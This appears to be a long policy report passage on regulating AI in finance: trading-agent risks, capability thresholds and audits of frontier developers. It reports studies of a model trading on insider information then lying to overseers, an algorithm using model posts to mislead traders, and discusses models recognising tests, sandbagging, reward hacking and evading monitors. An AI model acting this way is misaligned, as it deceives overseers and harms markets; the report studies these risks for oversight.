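An agent with a profit target may find an illegal way to reach it. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who told a language model to maximise profits and obey securities law. After receiving private information, the model traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another study, in which a trading algorithm controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social media feed. The algorithm learned to use the posts to mislead a trader that followed market sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

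Both experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in a real firm. The behaviour also makes supervision harder, because regulators normally deter people with fines, bans and prison, and Danielsson and Uthemann point out that rewards and punishments of this kind do not work on AI systems. Requiring a person to approve each trade would help only where the person can keep up, and competition pushes firms to remove that step.

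Capability probably matters more here than for the other mechanisms. A model that plans well and understands what its overseers can see can more easily find a scheme and hide it. An auditor could test for this behaviour before release, using much the same set-up as Scheurer and colleagues.

But greater capability may also make agents harder to fool. Wang and Saxena showed their three models old hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything after a fake press release from 2000. After a false 2013 report of an attack on the White House, posted from a hacked news account, Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini often recognised the hoax when the post named Barack Obama, and sold in only 28% of decisions. When the same post said "the President", it sold in 96%. Its apparent scepticism came largely from remembering the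 hoax, which would not help against a new one. A criminal could therefore bet against a share and publish a false story that prompts other people's agents to sell, without hacking any of them.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Training a leading model costs so much that most financial firms have to buy from a handful of companies. A shared model therefore carries the same danger as shared software, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that traditional stress tests would not capture it well because they track debts between banks. Reliance on a few suppliers predates AI, and four companies already supply more than half the market for financial risk management systems, according to the committee's figures.

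Greater capability tends to increase this dependence, because better models cost more to build and each firm has good reason to choose the best one available. A threshold would identify the few developers whose models matter most, but not which funds use them or for what. Ross and colleagues suggest making firms disclose which models they use, and auditing groups of models together for correlated behaviour. Their finding on suppliers also suggests that counting companies may not be enough, since models from rivals can make the same mistakes.

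### From laboratory markets to real ones

The simulations are good at showing that a mechanism can work and which conditions strengthen it, but much weaker at showing how likely a crash is, because the researchers choose the number of agents, the supply of buyers and often the shock. Wang and Saxena's basic market resembles that of a thinly traded share. They found that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times deeper than that, and note that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. For this to happen, all 1,500 would have to trade one stock on one model's decisions. The simulated markets also have only one asset, whose true value the researchers set.

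There is little evidence from AI agents trading with real money. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded 3,505 accounts that used the same Qwen model to trade joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", though only ten accounts had to sell within ten minutes for a cascade to be counted. Almost 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers, so the agents were far from all trading in the same direction.

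In a second group of agents, which traded mostly with pretend money, the platform's design strongly influenced behaviour. The screen listed only the three tokens that had risen most, and agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from this platform to several frontier models, they found no significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. A regulator worried about agents on such a platform would probably learn more from its settings than from the underlying model's capability.

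None of this shows how agents at competing banks and funds would behave together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. Measures of herding exist, but no study in the survey had applied them to live trading by agents.

Laboratory results may be more misleading about collusion than about the other mechanisms, because simple algorithms need a great deal of practice to learn to collude without understanding the market or their rivals. In the main simulations by Dou and colleagues, the algorithms tried each possible order about 1.3 million times on average through random exploration alone, in a market whose basic rules never changed. Few real markets stay the same for that long. Newer learning methods may need less practice. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*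 describes work by Frick in 2026 on algorithms that set prices for goods, in which a more modern method reached prices above the competitive level after much less training than Q-learning. If the same holds for trading, better algorithms could make collusion practical outside the laboratory while still being far too small and specialised to meet any threshold written for frontier models.

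## Where should the threshold lie, and what should it measure?

A capability threshold suits the cyber threat better than it suits trading algorithms, because the cyber threat comes mainly from the most capable models. The law then needs a way to identify those models. If a statute covered "any model able to break into a bank", someone would still have to decide which models qualify, preferably before they go on sale, so lawmakers have mostly chosen something easier to measure.

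Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four kinds, based on what they measure: the size of the developer, the cost of making the model, what the model does in tests, and how much people use it. They would match the measure to the law's purpose, so a law meant to spare startups can use revenue, while one meant to prevent hacking should use tests of a model's hacking ability. They also want lawmakers to consider when the measurement becomes available, how far experts agree on how to make it, and whether an outsider can check it. As an example of the need for outside checks, they cite a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them and saw little compliance.

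| Measure | When it becomes available | Can an outsider check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Partly, through the data centre's operator | Predicts capability less well each year |
| Perplexity | After the first stage of training | With access to the model at that stage | Misses later training |
| General benchmark score | After training | With access to the model | Tests become too easy |
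| Dangerous capability | After training | With access to the model | Models may underperform |
| Developer's size | At any time | Yes, from company accounts | Misses small developers with strong models |
| Number of users | After release | Only if someone keeps count | Too late to delay release |

### Counting operations

For language models, engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

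training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, according to danielxmed's *Scaling Laws*. At about six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

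Leading developers no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders have to guess them for models above the line. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in total. The formula then gives about 7.3 × 10^25. Such a model would be well above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 used in the California and New York laws. Nesov's earlier guess was about 3 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds, so a regulator should not rely on outside estimates to decide who is covered.

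Compute is a useful measure mainly because developers plan in advance how much a training run will use. They therefore know early whether the law will apply, and an authority that wants notice before training begins has few other measures to rely on. Data-centre operators can also confirm the amount, at least in principle.

Compute is a much weaker guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers increasingly use computation when the model answers a question, which a count of training operations does not include. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's output, which gives it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

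### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 after about 15 months and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A bill that took two years to pass could therefore miss the kind of model that prompted it, even if the threshold had been set ten times lower, at 10^25, as a precaution. The sixfold figure is an average for general ability, and the rate for hacking could be faster or slower.

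Training runs have not grown enough to bring the whole frontier over the 10^26 line. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that "future models will be much bigger", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

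Anthropic seems to count computation much as California does. The state's SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a trained model for good answers. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes this later training. The EU Act also counts other computation, such as that used to generate synthetic training data, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's figure covers that. The difference would hardly matter for a model at 7 × 10^25, which is already over the EU threshold, but it could determine whether a model just under 10^25 crosses it.

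Anthropic's disclosure, however, covers only "most" of its models, and Nesov points out that its largest, the Mythos and Fable models, could have used more. These include the model that alarmed central banks in the spring. A law can also impose some duties on any company that has trained one model above the threshold, so that the company is still regulated when it develops smaller models.

Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations, 机器之心 reports. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that this threshold, in a draft bill written by Anthropic, would eventually cover much smaller companies. Sacks is probably right that it will cover more companies, since cheaper chips let more developers reach any fixed threshold. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a startup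 that uses 10^25 operations to train a model 15 months from now will have one as good as today's 10^26 models.

Whether the law should cover that startup depends on the law's purpose. If the law targets a dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall by a factor of about six each year, and it will cover more and more companies. If it targets the leading developers, the threshold should rise as they advance, so that older models are no longer covered. Finance mostly needs the first kind of threshold, because a bank's unrepaired software remains just as vulnerable to last year's model after a better one appears. Even so, when many open-weight models already have an ability, restricting one more model achieves little.

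### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that responds to better training methods as well as to more computation. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

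log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were tossing a coin each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call the logarithm "pretraining loss".

OpenAI put the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, with each promising not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits with safeguards before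 each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). These limits would be promises between companies, but a regulator could use them to decide which models to inspect.

Perplexity has advantages as a threshold measure because it summarises broad ability in one number and does not top out as ordinary tests do. It can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and might provide early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

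It could also give regulators very little time. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, and its unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the 2026 rate, the company would get from there to that range in two and a half to four months. The trend may be somewhat less steep. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test text.

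### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own, and argued that perplexity would make a poor limit for three reasons.

A perplexity threshold misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress of recent years. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and o1 scored 142.5. The larger GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a worse capability score (137 against 149). A perplexity limit between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. This seems close to a decisive objection to using perplexity alone.

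Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. A developer could worsen its score by changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective, without necessarily making the finished model worse. Customers never see the score, so the developer loses nothing. To report a lower score on a general capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

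Finally, Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic ran automated audits of four recent models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored worst (3.19), and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored best (2.67). But the audits covered only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens. On present evidence, it is hard to say which danger is greater.

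Mowshowitz also points out that companies' scores are not comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently and use different data. Anthropic's published figures run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, far below OpenAI's, but this does not show that Claude 1 was better than GPT-6. A legal threshold would need a standard test text, kept secret so that developers could not train on it, and a common unit such as loss per character. Even then, a regulator would not know which abilities to expect from a model that crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

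A perplexity threshold would also become outdated, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

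### Testing what a model can do

As models improve, general benchmarks stop being useful as thresholds. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately reach is around 93%. A legal threshold of 85% would have singled out the leading models in 2023, but two years later it would not have distinguished between frontier models.

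One answer is to combine many tests and add harder ones over time, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. Kaplan used Anthropic's version of this index. Such an index would work better than a single test, but a law that relied on it would give whoever chose the tests considerable power over who was covered. It also cannot distinguish a model that is good at mathematics from one that is good at breaking into computer systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

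Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what the law is meant to address. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers already specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators can test for this by giving novices a simulated version of the task, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing how often each group succeeds. For cyberattacks, Bommasani and colleagues suggest a threshold based on how well a model identifies software vulnerabilities.

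Test results arrive only after training, which may be too late to prevent theft or risky internal use. They can also understate a model's capabilities. A model may refuse to write an attack because of its safety training, although a determined user could get around the refusal. The tester may also have given it poor tools or too little time. A developer close to the threshold has little reason to bring out the model's best performance, and a model that recognises a test could itself hold back. The Fable 5.2 result shows that models can recognise tests, but not that Fable 5.2 held back.

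Kaplan's point that a capability score is costly to fake is less reassuring here because it applies to general ability, which customers pay for. A developer could weaken a model's performance on hacking tests alone, and most customers would never notice.

A high score is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A law could allow for this by letting a high score bring a model under the rules, but not letting a low score exempt a model that already meets another criterion.

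### The developer's size and the model's users

Thresholds based on revenue or headcount are easy to check and spare small companies the paperwork, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against the usual versions. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had few employees by the standards of large corporations. A headcount rule might exclude all three and cover a supermarket chain experimenting with AI.

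A measure specific to AI, such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or its total computation, would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for such a measure. Kaplan says compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because developers use so much of it on experiments, even though a single training run may need less. Regulators could therefore use a company's total computation to identify a frontier developer even if each of its models stayed below 10^26. They would still miss a small group that copied or modified someone else's model.

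The number of users measures dependence on a model. The AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This number is zero on the day of release, so it cannot justify delaying the release. For open-weight models, the number may never be known, since people can run their own copies without telling the developer.

### The case for a line despite its flaws

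Without a threshold, either the rules would cover every student who trains a model, or officials would choose their targets one by one. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. Commenters on a draft of their report disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but all acknowledged that these thresholds have significant flaws.

Much of the disagreement fades if crossing the first threshold only leads to a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues think compute may work best as a cheap initial filter of this kind. A developer above the threshold would notify the authority and submit its model for testing, and only the test results could lead to a restriction. The threshold should be low, provided that the first duties are light, because testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, while a dangerous model below the threshold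 would not be examined at all. Sacks's objection has much more force if heavy duties apply as soon as a company crosses 10^25.

The threshold also has to change over time. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide for changing the measure itself as well as the number, because adjusting the number doesn't help if the measure no longer tracks danger. The EU Act allows for some of this. The Commission may consider a model's size, data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that falls below the numerical threshold.

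A flexible threshold makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the rules will apply to them. Cutting the compute threshold sixfold every year on a fixed schedule would be predictable, but it would write one uncertain estimate into law. An authority with discretion could respond to new evidence, but it might also act arbitrarily or slowly. A reasonable compromise might be a published threshold that is reviewed regularly, plus a power to add particular models for stated reasons.

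### What a threshold for financial stability would add

According to 机器之心, Kaplan would track not only perplexity but also a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additional measures suit a concern that people will lose control of AI, but none of them directly measures the danger to payments or trading.

For the cyber threat, the threshold would have to measure whether a model can find flaws in the software that banks share and turn them into working attacks, how much that costs, and how long it takes compared with the time banks need to install fixes. A threshold set at completing all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack would have covered the newest models in the spring of 2026. But because the best models already complete it, the test cannot rank their successors. A financial authority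 would need a supply of harder tests, including some with active defenders, which this one lacked.

Counting business users is not enough to measure a model's reach. Ten thousand small shops using a model to write adverts matter less to financial stability than two clearing houses using it to move collateral. The count would have to weight each firm by what it does, how hard its service is to replace, and whether the model has any control over that service. It should also include suppliers, since a bank that has never bought the model may depend on software that the model wrote. Developers who sell through cloud companies may not know any of this, but financial supervisors could ask the banks.

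Either cyber ability or reach should be enough on its own to put a model over the threshold. A model that can break into banks is dangerous even if no bank uses it, and a mediocre model used by every large bank could cause trouble by making the same error at all of them. A threshold that required both would have missed the unreleased models that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography announced on 5 December, because those models had no outside users. A test of cyber ability limited to ordinary software flaws might have missed them too.

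## What can an audit of a frontier model establish?

Once a model crosses a threshold, an auditor has to find out how dangerous it is, and how much they can learn depends heavily on what they get to see. An outsider who can only send requests to a finished model might show that it can break into a payments program, but could not tell whether the developer's staff had already used the model for months without safeguards.

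### What auditors examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give auditors two jobs: checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judging its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A developer that honestly describes weak precautions could pass the first check and fail the second.

The design covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; harm the model causes that nobody intended; theft of the model or of users' data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would test what the model can do and try to get past its safeguards. They would also examine the company, including how it protects the model, how staff use the model internally and who decides that a release is safe.

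An audit of a model alone would give a bank supervisor only part of what it needs to know about an agent that a bank has connected to its payment systems, because the agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

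Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst failures could happen earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. It adds that much of the risk depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model in use, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, has an interest in the argument because it wants deeper access for its own staff. But the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good example of the problem, because it happened too early in development for tests of a final version to catch.

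### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and their findings cover the whole company rather than mainly one system.

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved in practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. The leading developers should soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technology or organisation to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

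Suppose Alder, the developer in the earlier example, says that only its security team used Heron before release. At AAL-1, an auditor might have to accept this. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview staff and compare their answers with internal records. The auditor would need AAL-4 to be confident that Alder had not altered the records.

Every audit now available therefore relies to some extent on trusting the developer. This matters little if an authority restricts a model because of what an audit found, since a working break-in is real whether or not the developer has been candid. An authority needs much more assurance if it leaves a model on the market because an audit found nothing.

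Several of the paper's 48 contributors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which audit AI developers, so they stand to gain from a larger role for auditors. But they give their own profession an unflattering assessment, placing its best existing work on the lowest level.

### Auditors inside the companies

For a review in October 2025, METR relied on interviews with employees, written answers and internal documents that Anthropic shared. A year later, METR had staff inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks.

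Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

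Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But a trade secret can also be the information a reader needs to judge a risk.

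OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans a separate assessment of its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
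- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

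Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its tighter terms in full. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for further access, and covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce must not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the pilots as a whole fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

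The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because Apollo expects some of the worst failures to occur in those models. The ban would also have stopped an auditor from publishing December's cryptography findings, which came from unreleased models.

### How METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious published audit examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters to any authority that relies on delay, because faster progress shortens the time before a more capable model arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR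 took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

The main measure was how fast Anthropic's models gained points on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier:

acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, so a year at the new pace brought nearly two years of progress at the old one. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

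Because the measure is a ratio, an error about the earlier period affects it as much as an error about the later one. If Anthropic's models had improved a quarter faster before October 2025 than their scores indicate, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

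Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Faster individual work may not speed up model development as much if researchers still have to wait for training runs. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

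Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check, partway through the assessment, on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

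Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Anyone worried about the pace of AI has reason not to publish such details, so the concern is not only commercial. But the most informative evidence about acceleration will often also be the most useful to rivals, so this reason could justify withholding almost anything important. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

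The audit revealed more about Anthropic's own risk report. Brinsa recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two but said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and testing a finished model could not have revealed that omission.

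The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her own reading of the assessment and the policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her and calls on Congress to subpoena the full report.

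In May, an earlier audit by METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR was not persuaded by the report's argument, which relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

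### How a bank examination differs

Like bank examiners, embedded evaluators sit in the company's offices, read unpublished records and question staff, but their legal position is quite different. A bank must open its books to its examiners, and if it does not fix a serious problem, the regulator can order it to. The examiners' ratings normally stay confidential, partly because a bad one could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

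| | Bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | Anthropic's consent | Six-week agreement |
| Extent of access | The bank's books, records and staff | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, tests and records |
| Publication | Findings normally confidential | METR publishes, with redactions in predefined categories | Transluce publishes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
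| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | None | None |

Because of these differences, secrecy weakens METR's work more than a bank examiner's. The public does not need to see a bank examiner's evidence, because the regulator can act on it. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to persuade the company, its customers or lawmakers, and each redaction leaves it with less evidence to do so. A public authority with full access and the power to restrict a model could work effectively with much more secrecy than METR can. The redaction terms for METR's embedded team are at least narrower than those for the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

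An AI auditor may also hold more dangerous secrets than a financial one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no examination by FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, has ever produced a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would soon produce one and become a prime target for spies. METR has already had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

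Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a government acts, these evaluators resemble bank examiners only as far as the company allows.

### How far to trust the findings

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how to measure some of the risks. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on behavioural tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.

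Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to audit models without an agreed measure of total risk. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluator tries to prove them true or false. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But this method will not reveal dangers that the developer's claims don't cover, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

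This objection matters less to financial authorities than to people who worry about loss of control. If an auditor says that a model can break into a payments program, another expert can repeat the attack and check whether it works. Even an incomplete list of confirmed attacks would help banks decide what to repair.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that changes to a model, its software or its use can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, return after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

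On 5 November, METR published its view of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. At 1.9 times the old pace of progress, models advance as much in that time as they once did in about seven months. A banking regulator that waited as long for an audit of a model with advanced cyber abilities might receive it after attackers had the same abilities.

More frequent audits would need more experts, who are scarce and increasingly work for the companies. METR spent about half a person-year on one main question at one developer. Money may be a smaller obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations work together when none has all the skills needed, and that the field set up an accreditation system so that rapid growth does not lower standards.

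The auditors' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it audits, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

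The evidence from November suggests that Gyges goes too far, because auditors do not only tell companies what they want to hear. METR published a higher estimate than Anthropic had given the public, criticised the company's wording and told readers how much evidence was missing. Bot Mutiny notes that evaluators have also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

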